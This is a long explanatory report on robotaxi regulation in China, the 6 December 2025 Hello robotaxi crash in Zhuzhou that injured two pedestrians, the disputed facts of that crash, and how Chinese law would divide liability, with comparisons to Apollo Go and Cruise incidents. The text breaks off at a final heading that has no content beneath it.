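# The Hello robotaxi crash in Zhuzhou, the Wuhan outage and robotaxi safety in China

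## What is a robotaxi, and how does China permit one?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with or without a staff member on board. On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi belonging to the Chinese bike-sharing company Hello hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan province. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. According to a claim made in May 2026, these two events shifted the sector's attention from ride volume and city coverage to safety. Testing that claim requires knowing how the cars worked before the crash, who allowed them on the road, and which achievements their operators advertised.

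### What Level 4 means in practice

Engineers grade driving automation on six levels, from 0 to 5, and China's own version of the scale has been in force since March 2022. At Level 3, the automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive the car) drives under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, it drives within a set area and under set conditions, and nobody needs to take over. Robotaxis are Level 4, according to a survey of the industry by the news magazine The Wire China. A Level 5 system would drive on any road in any conditions.

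A Level 4 car may still carry a safety driver, a staff member who can take control, usually because the permit for that stage of testing requires one. Having a safety driver doesn't change the car's level. Safety drivers have become rare in the largest cities. *Robotaxi on the Road* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group study, describes 79 test rides with four operators in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Only five of the rides had a safety driver.

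When a robotaxi has no staff on board, people in a control centre help it over a data link. Passengers barely notice this remote assistance. Wang and colleagues recorded a "suspected takeover" whenever a car stopped abruptly for no clear reason, stood for tens of seconds or minutes and then suddenly drove on, or whenever a safety driver took the controls. They counted three in 79 rides, but this is a guess based on what they could notice as passengers, and they would have missed quicker or smoother help. Remote staff remain a standard requirement in China, so even a "driverless" robotaxi has somebody watching it, although each person now looks after more cars than in earlier years.

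If the car cannot safely continue, it falls back on a minimal-risk response: by itself it pulls over, or simply stops in its lane.

All of this applies only inside the operating area, which can be small. China Daily's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025) describes the service that Apollo Go and the taxi company Dazhong opened in the Jinqiao area of Shanghai in August 2025. The service had five cars, covered about 25 square kilometres and ran on weekdays from 9 am to 6 pm. Passengers could get in and out only at about 70 designated stops.

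### The permit stages, with Shanghai as the example

In China, a robotaxi company needs a separate permit for each city and each stage. Shanghai has published its stages in unusual detail. The Shanghai People's Congress' *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality* (2022) cover cars with no driver or safety driver on board in Pudong, the city's large eastern district.

The company begins with road testing. It files a "safety self-declaration", which city and district departments confirm with the help of outside test bodies and experts, and the traffic police then issue a temporary number plate. The company must have a remote monitoring system, insurance, and trained staff who can control the car from a distance. The car must be able to make a minimal-risk response and must show other road users that it has no driver. It must also have completed a set distance or time on the road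 with a driver, without committing traffic violations or causing accidents, and with human intervention below a set rate. The car may not carry outside passengers during road testing.

The next stage is trial passenger service, officially called "demonstration application". To enter it, a company needs the same kind of clean record from its road tests. It may then carry passengers, but must explicitly warn them of the risks.

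A company can start charging fares in the paid demonstration service ("demonstration operation"). To qualify, the car needs a further clean record from the trial service. The company needs a road transport qualification or a partner that holds one, relatively fixed operating areas and hours, and a sound safety management system. The district's transport department, or the separate administration of the Lin-gang area, then issues operating certificates for the cars.

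For full commercial service, the vehicle must have "market access", meaning approval as a product, or recognition as the equivalent. It then gets ordinary registration instead of a temporary plate. The operator also needs a regular transport qualification.

Ge Lei, a manager at Dazhong's taxi arm, told China Daily that companies go through testing, trial rides and paid pilots first with safety drivers in the cars, then again without them. Dazhong and Apollo Go received a permit for Shanghai's Jiading district in April 2023 and gave test rides there with safety drivers. Their driverless pilot in Jinqiao began more than two years later.

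The Shanghai People's Congress also allowed some shortcuts. Officials may consider test results from outside Pudong. Once a company's cars have built up the prescribed record at one stage, it can apply for a whole batch of the same model, and an outside body checks a random sample for consistency. The company can therefore expand from a handful of cars to a large fleet without repeating the tests on each one. But the record covers only distance or time, violations, accidents and interventions. These describe how individual cars drive, so they wouldn't show how a hundred cars behave when the same fault affects them all.

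Shanghai issued its first eight permits for paid demonstration service on 26 July 2025. Newspapers and companies called these services "commercial", and in reports on Chinese robotaxis that word often means only that passengers pay, not that the cars have reached full commercial service. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026), the city issued permits of various types to 932 vehicles from 41 companies in 2025. Only 192 of these vehicles, or about one in five, had permits for paid demonstration service. They belonged to 13 companies and completed about 556,000 orders.

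Other cities use a similar sequence of stages under different names. Beijing's regulation, which took effect on 1 April 2025, covers vehicles at Level 3 and above, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Passes Regulations to Support, Govern Autonomous Driving Technologies* (2025). A vehicle in Beijing goes through road tests, demonstration applications and a safety evaluation before its operator can apply for a "road application pilot", as China Justice Observer translates the term.

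### What cities decide and what the ministries decide

Cities decide where robotaxis may drive. In Shanghai, the municipal transport department chooses the roads together with the police and two other departments, and by the end of 2025 it had opened 3,173 roads, covering about a third of the city's area. Cities also decide which companies move up a stage, and they can add conditions. Shanghai requires every robotaxi company to work with a traditional taxi operator, which China Daily describes as unique among the pilot cities. Sometimes a district gives the approval. Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, approved a driverless commercial trial by the operator Pony.ai in December 2023, and Bao'an, a district of Shenzhen, issued a commercial pilot permit in January 2024.

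In July 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), Ministry of Public Security and Ministry of Transport jointly issued trial rules for road testing and demonstration application. Every test car needs a certificate and a temporary plate, and the company must insure it for at least 5 million yuan and be able to monitor it remotely in real time. These national rules cover testing and trial passenger service, but for paid demonstration service, operators have relied on cities' own rules.

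Each ministry also has its own responsibilities outside the joint rules. MIIT oversees vehicle makers and their products, including market access. In November 2023, it and three other ministries opened a pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 models ready for mass production. Public security authorities, including the traffic police, register vehicles, punish violations and determine liability after accidents. The Ministry of Transport regulates the taxi trade, setting rules on who may carry paying passengers, in what vehicles and with what staff.

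The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a safety officer on board "conditionally" and "highly" automated taxis (Levels 3 and 4). Only "fully" automated taxis (Level 5) may rely on remote officers, with the city government's approval and at least one officer for every three vehicles. Read literally, the guidelines require a person in every robotaxi in China, but Baidu reported in November 2025 that all its operations in mainland cities were fully driverless.

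The most likely explanation is the scope of the guidelines. The Chinese Ministry of Transport applies them to vehicles that already have product approval from the industry authorities. A robotaxi with a temporary plate in a city's demonstration programme falls outside that definition, and the city's own rules govern who must be on board. If this is right, most of the driverless service open to the public in 2025 operated under local permission and the trial rules for testing, while there were still no approved vehicles for the regular national taxi rules to cover.

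Cities issue the permits, but central authorities can pressure them to stop. New permits paused once in 2024, and on 29 April 2026 reports emerged of the permit freeze, a nationwide halt in new Level 4 permits.

### The sector in late 2025

Three operators dominated the robotaxi business just before the Zhuzhou crash. Baidu's Apollo Go was the largest by rides. Baidu (2025) reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, more than three times as many as a year earlier, and a weekly average above 250,000 in October. The cumulative total passed 17 million in November. Baidu said the service covered 22 cities worldwide as of October, but did not give a fleet size in its operational highlights.

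Pony.ai, a start-up listed in New York and Hong Kong, led in fleet size. It had 961 robotaxis on 23 November 2025 and planned to have 3,000 by the end of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Pony AI plans to triple robotaxi fleet to 3000 by 2026* (2025). By the end of December it had about 1,160. The fleet kept growing after the crash and reached 1,975 by 30 June 2026, according to a report on the company's second-quarter results by AutoTechInsight, a car industry news service.

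WeRide, the third of the group, had expanded furthest abroad. On 31 October 2025 it had more than 1,600 autonomous vehicles, including nearly 750 robotaxis. On its earnings call it said it had Level 4 fleets in 11 countries and more than 30 cities, but that count includes other vehicles, such as driverless buses. About 200 of its robotaxis were in the Middle East, so the robotaxi total overstates its presence in China.

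Wang and colleagues put the leading operators' combined fleet in China at "several thousand vehicles" at the end of 2025. By comparison, the country had nearly 1.4 million conventional taxis and more than 7 million ride-hailing drivers, according to The Wire China.

City coverage is a looser measure than fleet size because it depends on what kind of activity is counted. In spring 2025, China Daily's *Flexible policies bode well for driverless vehicles* reported that more than 50 Chinese cities had pilot policies for autonomous driving. A year later, *China’s Robotaxi Sector Advances Commercialization as Key Players Hit New Milestones* (2026), from the regional news site iChongqing, reported 26 cities with Level 4 commercial pilots but named only six hubs. Wang and colleagues counted only cities where fully driverless services charged the public a fare, and found seven or more at the end of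 2025. Their figure is the most useful guide to how many cities let an ordinary passenger pay for a ride in a car with no driver.

Operators had reasons to expand their fleets. Small fleets mean long waits, which averaged about 11 minutes in the Boston Consulting Group's test rides, and new users said coverage and service efficiency most needed improvement. Expansion also made more financial sense than before. Pony.ai's finance chief, Leo Haojun Wang, told The Wire China that each earlier car, at more than a million yuan, had added to the company's losses. Its seventh-generation car cost 70% less than the sixth. Pony.ai said a car's daily revenue in Guangzhou now covered its running costs, including the wages of remote staff. The company as a whole still lost money, as did WeRide. New operators were also entering the market, including Hello, which hoped to have as many as 50,000 robotaxis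 by 2027.

The companies advertised safety in late 2025, mostly as distance or time. Baidu's operational highlights cited 240 million autonomous kilometres, 140 million of them fully driverless, "with an outstanding safety record", but gave no number of crashes or injuries. Pony.ai cited 60 million kilometres without a major accident and said its insurance fee per vehicle was half that of a typical taxi. WeRide reported more than 2,300 days of safe public operation. These figures can't be used to rank the three companies, because a total of days leaves out how many cars were on the road and the meaning of "major accident" depends on who defines it. Total kilometres also increase with the size of a fleet and total days with its age, so neither shows passengers how often the cars had problems.

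## What happened in Zhuzhou on 6 December 2025?

On 6 December 2025, one of Hello's robotaxis hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou. Hello had set up its robotaxi company only six months earlier, in June, with the payments group Ant and the battery maker CATL, and had begun trial rides in Zhuzhou in August. The police do not appear to have published a report on the crash. Public information about it comes from brief confirmations that police and hospital staff gave to Chinese media, videos posted online, and the accounts of residents and unnamed insiders.

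### The trial service before the crash

The Zhuzhou trial was small. Five days after the crash, Zhang reported for the business news service Yicai, in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*, that Hello ran 20 to 30 cars a day across the stretches of road where it had permission to drive. Hello's local head had said that drivers in a control centre could take over at any time. By August the company's robotaxis had covered a little over 70,000 kilometres without an accident. That distance is too short to prove much about their safety. A car that seriously injured someone once every 500,000 kilometres, on average, would still have a nearly 90% chance of driving 70,000 kilometres without doing so.

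The clean record may have ended on 28 November, eight days before the crash. *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, an article by Zhou and Lin for the news site Jiemian, describes a Zhuzhou passenger's report that her Hello robotaxi struck another vehicle and then drove on for roughly 200 metres to her destination. She noticed no sign that anyone had taken over remotely, but customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened. Chinese traffic rules require a driver to stop immediately after a collision and preserve the scene.

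If her account is right, the car did not make a minimal-risk response when it should have. Either the automated driving system did not detect the collision or did not treat it as a reason to stop, or someone in the control centre knew about it and let the car continue. Hello kept its Zhuzhou service running.

### The morning of 6 December

Zhuzhou's traffic police received an emergency call at around 10 am on Saturday 6 December, and officers and ambulances went to the scene. Zhang reported that the police confirmed this to the Chinese outlet Jimu News. The collision happened at roughly the time of the call, but nobody has published the exact time.

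Local authorities said the robotaxi was heading south and had just passed a crosswalk, according to Ngo (2025) in *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care*. Ngo, who writes for the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, drew on the car news site CarNewsChina, so the official statement is available only at second or third hand. *A Cornered Beast*, Sun's critical article about Hello, which the business site TMTPost carried in June 2026, gives the street as Yanjiang Road.

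Most of the other details of the scene come from videos, which show the number 3009 and the words "Hello Autonomous Driving" on the car's body. Zhou and Lin described footage of police officers and bystanders lifting the car at a crosswalk to free a person trapped underneath. Ngo wrote that the trapped person wore a helmet and was bleeding from the face. A photograph shows the second victim lying behind the car. All the press accounts describe both victims as pedestrians, and none mentions a scooter or bicycle at the scene, although the helmet might mean that the trapped person had been riding one.

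Ambulances took the victims, a man and a woman, to hospital. Staff at the Hunan Provincial Hospital of Traditional Chinese Medicine confirmed to several media outlets that they had treated two injured people.

### What is disputed or unknown

#### Whether the pedestrians were on the crosswalk

The Wire China reported that the car ran over the two people "at a crosswalk". According to Ngo, the authorities described the car as just beyond one. Sun wrote that the pedestrians were "crossing normally" near the crosswalk when the car suddenly left its path and struck them.

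Sun's version is the most damaging to Hello and also the least well supported. Sun gives no source and dates the crash to June 2025, two months before Hello started its trial in Zhuzhou. The videos don't settle the matter either, because the footage that journalists described shows the rescue. A car can travel some distance after hitting someone, so its final position doesn't show where the two people were when it hit them. None of these accounts mentions a traffic light or explains who had right of way.

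#### Whether a safety driver was aboard

Neither Hello nor the police have said publicly whether a safety driver or a passenger was in car 3009. Some indirect evidence suggests that Hello ran cars in Zhuzhou without safety drivers. Its local head spoke of drivers in a control centre, and the passenger on 28 November learned only from customer service that a safety operator had stepped in. She would presumably have noticed a staff member taking the controls in front of her. An empty driver's seat on 6 December is therefore plausible, but this is still a guess, because the November ride was in a different car.

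It is also unknown whether anyone in the control centre was watching car 3009 or tried to stop it. Hello said its remote drivers could take over "at any time", but this does not show how quickly they would notice a person in the car's path.

#### Whether the car braked, and whether the wet road mattered

Only one person with apparent inside knowledge has offered an explanation. This unnamed source told The Wire China that cleaning work had left the road wet and slick and that the vehicle "couldn't stop in time". This suggests that the car braked, but too late or with too little grip. Residents independently told Jiemian that the city had sprayed its streets heavily for days and left them slippery, which makes the claim of a wet road fairly credible.

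It is unclear whether the water contributed to the crash. A car needs more distance to stop on a wet surface, but a careful driver allows for that by slowing down, and an automated driving system should do the same. If the insider is right, the next step would be to establish how fast the car was going as it approached the crosswalk and when it detected the two people. Nobody has published either figure.

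Sun's claim that the car veered points to a different kind of failure, in steering or in the choice of path. Both explanations could be wrong, but they are compatible, since a car that brakes hard on a slick road may slide out of its lane.

Sun also quoted a supplier who said Hello had saved money by fitting too few sensors on the underside of its robotaxis, which could prevent them from detecting obstacles on the road surface. The supplier did not claim that this caused the Zhuzhou crash. Sensors under a car would matter more for detecting a person already beneath it than for seeing two people ahead. The claim also seems to conflict with reports that car 3009 was a model made by Baidu, which would mean Hello didn't design it.

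#### How badly the victims were hurt

According to The Wire China, the hospital confirmed to local media that both pedestrians were treated in intensive care. Ngo also reported two people in intensive care. Zhang wrote only that the treatment had been confirmed by hospital workers, who gave no details of the victims' condition. These reports could all be accurate if different staff spoke to different outlets.

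All About Industries' *Robotaxi accident at the worst possible moment* mentions only one person in intensive care. It relies on CarNewsChina, whose headline says two, so the lower number is probably a mistake in the retelling. The best-supported version is that both people were in intensive care. That is the main reason for calling their injuries serious, as nobody has published a diagnosis. Accounts from 2026 mention neither a death nor a recovery.

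### The suspension of the service

Hello's cars stopped taking passengers in Zhuzhou within days. The company's customer service told Chinese media that it had suspended autonomous driving there. The app still offered robotaxis to users in Zhuzhou and in Liyang, a city in Jiangsu province where Hello also ran them, but anyone who tried to book one was told it was "out of service". Videos on social media showed several of the cars leaving a local facility. Sun later confirmed that the suspension covered both cities.

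Accounts differ on who ordered the halt in Zhuzhou and how far it went. According to the first reports, which were based on information from customer service, the company made the decision. The Wire China wrote that the authorities had suspended Hello's operations. In an article on Hello's latest funding round, the newspaper National Business Daily reported that Zhuzhou suspended the operation of all driverless vehicles after the crash (赵, 2026, *哈啰Robotaxi再获1亿美元融资，投后估值近30亿美元，两轮出行巨头能否在自动驾驶赛道突围？*).

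Hello probably stopped its cars first and the city then imposed its own halt, but no text of a city order has been found to confirm its date or scope. If 赵 is right that the halt covered more than Hello, the city treated the crash as a reason to doubt driverless vehicles in general rather than as one company's failure. It isn't clear whether the halt affected any other operator, since none of these reports names another driverless service in Zhuzhou.

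The suspension in Zhuzhou lasted at least six months. Sun wrote that the service had not resumed as of May 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026), an entry created on 18 June in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also describes it as suspended. 赵 does not mention a restart in September. By then Hello had moved on to larger cities. Its own model, the HR1, which was not the car in the crash, went into mass production in July 2026. The company had built more than 100 and sent the first to Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

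### The police investigation

Hello's customer service told the state-run China News Service that the company was cooperating with the authorities' investigation. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, the police later collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the vehicle. This information deserves some caution because the summary appears to be its only accessible source and doesn't make clear which of the four press reports it lists the information came from. Both steps would be normal, however, after a crash with serious injuries.

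The editors give no detail about the evidence, the testers or the results. In principle, tests could answer many of the open questions. The car's stored data should contain its speed, its braking and steering, what its sensors detected and whether a remote operator sent a command. A physical inspection could show whether the brakes or tyres were faulty.

By early December 2026, a year after the crash, no finding of fault appears to have been published in Chinese or English. Zhang noted on 11 December 2025 that local authorities had not released an accident report, and Zhou and Lin wrote that police had yet to determine fault. The Wire China still described the cause as unclear in early 2026. In September, 赵 discussed Hello's safety record at some length and recounted the crash and the suspension, but did not mention a finding. The police may have reached a conclusion and given it only to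 the people involved. Without a published finding, outsiders' claims that the automated driving system, the wet road or the pedestrians caused the crash remain guesses.

Police findings about robotaxis can become public quickly. On 1 June 2026, a Pony.ai robotaxi changing lanes in Beijing's Yizhuang area braked suddenly when it was partly in the new lane, and the car behind hit it. The robotaxi then drove away. By 7 June, the press was reporting that traffic police had found the robotaxi fully responsible, according to 快科技's *小马智行无人车撞车后直接驶离* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Pony.ai said that a remote safety operator knew about the collision immediately, that the car then stopped in a safe place, and that ground staff took photographs and called the police after it stopped.

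That case was much simpler than the one in Zhuzhou because nobody was hurt, the collision was caught on video, and a familiar rule about changing lanes decided it. Still, it resembles the Zhuzhou passenger's account of 28 November, in which a robotaxi also left the scene of a collision and its operator said a person had been involved remotely. 快科技 noted that China still lacked clear rules on whether a driverless car should stop and wait after an accident or drive on.

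### Was it China's first serious robotaxi injury accident?

Within days, people in the industry were calling the crash the first of its kind in China, usually with some hedging. An insider quoted in Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) said it "may be" the first known robotaxi accident in China to cause serious injury. Zhang's industry sources called it "likely the first" in the country's autonomous vehicle market. Some later accounts dropped the hedge or the word "serious". Sun, for example, called it the first publicly reported robotaxi crash in China to cause injuries.

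An accident in Wuhan on 7 July 2024 casts doubt on Sun's version. A driverless Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian there, and a clip on social media showed a person lying on the ground in front of the car with traffic police nearby. Baidu told Caixin that the car had started to move when its light turned green and had "minor contact" with a pedestrian who was crossing on red (*Baidu Robotaxi Accident Shines Spotlight on Safety of Unmanned Cars*, 2024). A Baidu representative said that the pedestrian suddenly ran across the road (Liu, *Baidu RoboTaxi Bumps Into Jaywalker*, 2024). The pedestrian went to hospital, where, according to Baidu, an examination found no obvious external injuries (ABC News, *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*). The Wire China later described the injuries as minor.

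Nearly everything known about the Wuhan collision comes from Baidu, whose car was involved, but nothing in the public accounts suggests an injury as serious as those in Zhuzhou. Many people on social media sided with Baidu because the pedestrian had reportedly crossed against the light.

In August 2025 another Apollo Go car drove into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. The passenger was unharmed, according to The Wire China, so it does not count as an injury accident. As a driving error it was arguably as bad as anything alleged in Zhuzhou, because a pit is stationary and a car that fails to recognise one could easily kill its passenger. Zhang also mentioned that several Pony.ai robotaxis had caught fire, but did not report any injuries.

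None of these cases contradicts the description, as long as it includes both "serious" and "publicly known". "Publicly known" is necessary because the comparison would not include an earlier serious injury that neither the company, the police nor a bystander made public.

The Wire China found a close parallel only abroad, in San Francisco in 2023. A robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian more than six metres there. The pedestrian survived, and General Motors eventually gave up the robotaxi project. In Zhuzhou, a person also ended up beneath the car, but nobody has disclosed how far it moved after hitting them.

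## Who answers for the Zhuzhou crash?

Hello will probably have to answer first for the injuries in Zhuzhou, because it ran the service. Whether it could pass some of the cost to a supplier depends on whose technology was driving car 3009, which neither Hello nor Baidu, the likely supplier, has made public.

### Who supplied the car

Hello, Ant and CATL committed more than 3 billion yuan to their joint robotaxi company, Shanghai Zaofu Intelligent Technology. Alibaba invested in September 2025, according to 赵. That month the company presented its robotaxi, the HR1, the model for its planned fleet of 50,000. Gasgoo's *Hello unveils first purpose-built Robotaxi 'HR1'* (2025) lists four partners that signed agreements at the launch: the car brand Venucia, Alibaba Cloud, the chip designer Horizon Robotics and the sensor maker Hesai.

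Hello's trial in Zhuzhou was already running by then, with other cars. Car 3009 was very likely a Baidu model. Ngo cited reports that it was an Apollo RT6, which Baidu makes, and an unnamed source told The Wire China that Hello had acquired vehicles from Apollo Go. According to a summary attached to Caixin's article, too, Hello bought a batch of robotaxis from Baidu, but the summary adds little on its own because an AI program wrote it and misdated the crash to 2024.

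It is less certain whose software the car was running. The Caixin summary describes Baidu as the provider of Hello's self-driving technology, and the AI Incident Database lists Baidu as an alleged developer of the system. A former employee told Zhou and Lin that Hello's team relied heavily on off-the-shelf technology and developed few algorithms itself. If so, Hello would have had good reason to keep the software that came with the cars. But Hello was also developing an automated driving system for the HR1 and could have tested it on the cars it had bought. Nobody has said which version was running on 6 December or who was responsible for updating it.

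The source of the cars' maps is even less clear. Robotaxis commonly use high-precision maps that record details such as lanes, kerbs and crosswalks. Hello considered buying Baidu's but did not go ahead, according to Zhou and Lin. It may have made its own, used another supplier's, or received some with the cars. If car 3009 combined Baidu's software with somebody else's maps, Apollo Go's safety record in other cities would be a poor guide to how the car should have performed in Zhuzhou.

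Hello most likely handled remote assistance itself, since it had its own control centre. It's unclear whether Baidu supplied the software for that centre or trained the staff.

### Was Hello moving too fast?

The source who spoke to The Wire China partly blamed Hello's "hasty rollout". The source thought Hello had bought the cars but lacked the data, operating experience and supporting infrastructure to run them safely, and said it "tried to accomplish in months what took others years". The source is anonymous and could have an interest in blaming Hello, but others have made similar criticisms. A person in the sector told Zhou and Lin that the short development period left little time to gather data. In September 2026 Chen Liteng, an analyst at the Chinese research group 网经社, told 赵 that Hello's safety validation had not kept up with its commercial launch. Chen thought the fast expansion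 typical of internet companies conflicted with an industry that needs long development and puts safety first.

The dates and distances support them. Hello began trial rides about two months after founding the robotaxi company. In late 2025, Pony.ai cited a total distance more than 800 times what Hello's cars had covered by August.

The comparison is partly unfair to Hello if its cars ran Baidu's software, because they would then have benefited from Baidu's much longer testing. But an operator still has to choose suitable roads, check the maps, maintain the cars, staff the control centre and decide when to stop the service. Hello kept its cars running after the collision that a passenger reported on 28 November. If her account is right, that decision is stronger evidence of poor safety management than the company's age is.

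Hello did not respond to The Wire China's questions. Baidu did not comment on the crash, and CATL said it was not involved in the robotaxi business's daily operations, according to the Caixin summary. Li Zhichao, the finance chief of Hello's robotaxi business, answered Zhao's questions about safety in September 2026. Li described a system with six layers of safety redundancy (backups that take over when a part fails), supported by large AI models and continuous data collection, and said development had gone according to plan. In the published answers, Li did not address what went wrong in Zhuzhou or the charge that Hello had started too early.

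### How the law would divide the loss

#### Fault

The traffic police first decide who was at fault. Under article 47 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, a motor vehicle must slow down as it approaches a crosswalk and stop if pedestrians are crossing. On a road without traffic signals, it must also give way to pedestrians who cross elsewhere. Article 62 requires pedestrians to use a crosswalk or other crossing facility where there is one, and to obey its signals.

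The blame therefore depends partly on where the two pedestrians were, which is disputed. If they were on a crosswalk and not crossing against a red light, Hello would find it hard to avoid most or all of the blame. If they were crossing just beyond the crosswalk, the police could assign them some of it.

These rules are harder to apply when nobody is driving. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argued in China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026) that the current rules for conventional vehicles cannot apply directly to automated ones, because they are built around a driver and the driver's mistakes. This is a serious problem for penalties such as fines and licence points, which have to be given to a person. It is less of a problem for compensation, because Article 76 of the law, which divides the loss, refers to the "motor vehicle's side", which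 can include a company.

The lawyers quoted after the crash expected that company to be Hello. Zhang reported that He Huan of Beijing Lantai Law Firm said the operator must bear civil liability first, whether the cause was a system failure, a misjudgment by the algorithm or poor management. You Yunting of Shanghai DeBund Law Firm was more cautious. He told Zhou and Lin that responsibility would depend on the police finding, and that if the police blamed a Level 4 car, the platform that operated it would be liable.

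#### Insurance

Compulsory traffic insurance pays first. Under limits set in September 2020, it covers up to 180,000 yuan for death or disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property. If the insured vehicle is not at fault, the limits fall to 18,000, 1,800 and 100 yuan. All these limits are per accident, so the two people hurt in Zhuzhou would share them.

Article 76 then divides the remaining loss. The vehicle's side pays all of it if the pedestrian was not at fault, and less if the pedestrian was partly at fault, depending on the degree of fault. Even if the vehicle's side did nothing wrong, it pays up to 10%, unless the pedestrian caused the collision on purpose.

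The table applies these rules to an invented case. One pedestrian has a loss of 1,000,000 yuan, with no property damage but enough disability and medical costs to use up both limits. The law sets no percentage for shared fault, so the second row assumes that a court makes the vehicle's side pay 60% of the remaining loss.

| Finding (illustrative) | Compulsory insurance pays | Vehicle's side pays | Pedestrian bears |
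|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robotaxi wholly at fault | 198,000 yuan | 802,000 yuan | 0 |
| Both at fault | 198,000 yuan | 481,200 yuan | 320,800 yuan |
| Pedestrian wholly at fault | 19,800 yuan | up to 98,020 yuan | at least 882,180 yuan |

The police finding matters a great deal to the pedestrian but might make little direct difference to Hello, because the company should have had further insurance. Zhang wrote that operators in a national pilot programme must insure each vehicle for at least 5 million yuan. That would more than cover the vehicle's share in all three rows.

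Hello probably did not belong to that programme. *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, a commentary by Duan, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, explains that a carmaker and an operator must apply together. The vehicle must first receive product approval, and a safety driver must sit in the driver's seat on public roads. No published source places Hello's Zhuzhou cars in such a scheme. However, the national trial rules require the same cover for ordinary test cars, so Hello probably needed it anyway.

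#### The claim against the maker

After paying, Hello or its insurer could try to recover the money from a supplier. China's Civil Code makes the producer liable for harm caused by a defective product. An injured person may claim from either the producer or the seller, and a seller who pays for a defect that the producer caused can claim the money back. The victims could therefore also sue the car's maker directly.

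In the table's first row, Hello's side could seek the full 802,000 yuan from the company responsible if tests showed that defective braking software was the only cause. If Hello had changed the software, used unsuitable maps or ignored a warning in its control centre, it would probably recover less or nothing. Hello's purchase contract for the cars could also limit a claim, but its terms are not public.

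You Yunting said technology suppliers could face additional liability if they knowingly supplied a defective system, but that this is difficult to prove because outsiders can rarely obtain the internal data needed. Hello should find it easier to prove this than the victims would, since it ran the car and presumably has at least some of the car's records. It might still need Baidu's help to explain why the software acted as it did.

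### The rules for cars without a driver

Some places have rules on who pays when a car with no driver crashes. Under Shenzhen's regulation, in force since August 2022, the owner or manager of a "fully" automated car must pay the vehicle's share of the compensation, and can then claim against the producer or seller if a defect caused the harm. Shanghai's rules for Pudong also make the company that owns the car pay first. It can then recover the money from the system's developer, the carmaker or an equipment supplier if they were responsible.

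Beijing traffic police found a Pony.ai robotaxi at fault for a lane-change collision in June 2026, even though it had no driver.

None of these local rules applied in Zhuzhou, but the national trial rules did. *智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范*, the consultation draft of those rules, allows provincial and city authorities to write their own detailed rules. It defines the testing company as the organisation that applies for the tests, runs them and "bears the corresponding responsibility". Under that definition, Hello could not easily argue that it had merely been using Baidu's car.

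Liyang, the other city where Hello ran robotaxis, has its own local rules. The city's *溧阳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则* (2025) covers road testing, trial passenger service and commercial demonstration. No equivalent from Zhuzhou is known, so it is safest to assume that the national trial rules and the Road Traffic Safety Law governed Hello's service there. But the national draft has a chapter on testing companies, drivers and vehicles, which suggests that the rules were meant for cars with a driver inside. If car 3009 had no driver inside, Hello presumably had some further local permission, and its terms could affect who answers for the crash.

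National law may soon become clearer. On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, began its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law, which has a separate chapter on automated vehicles. The manufacturer or importer would have to answer for traffic violations that happen in automated mode, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). A company that thinks a violation was unrelated to the automated driving function would have to prove it, as The Beijing News' *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (2026) explains. After an accident, police could take the car's data and would have to use qualified bodies for any technical tests. Compulsory insurance would also cover automated cars, under detailed rules from the central government.

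The draft would shift some responsibility away from operators. If it had been in force in December 2025 and car 3009 had broken article 47 in automated mode, the police would have turned to the car's manufacturer instead of Hello. The published summaries don't suggest that the draft would release operators from victims' separate claims for compensation. A new law would not normally apply to an earlier crash.

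### Hello's silence and the Cruise case

Hello has explained almost nothing about the crash. Its only known response in the first days came from customer service.

The Cruise case shows how much a company's handling of information can matter. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her, then dragged her while pulling over. The AI-written Caixin summary says she died, but this appears to be another of its errors, since Zhang reported that she survived.

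Cruise could plausibly say that a human driver had caused the first impact. The dragging caused the company much more trouble, because it initially failed to disclose it in full. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, citing risk to the public and misrepresentation by the company. In September 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Two months later Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

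Cruise was fined for misleading regulators. Hello isn't known to have done anything comparable, and no official has accused it of hiding evidence. It has kept quiet in public, but it may have given the police everything they asked for.

Its silence still leaves other people on the road unsure whether they face the same risk. If Baidu's software failed in Zhuzhou, the same fault could exist in Apollo Go's cars, of which Ngo counted about 1,000. If Hello's maps or control centre failed, Apollo Go's passengers would have less reason to worry. Either company could have settled this with a short technical explanation, without waiting for the police to decide who was to blame.

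### What Hello has changed since

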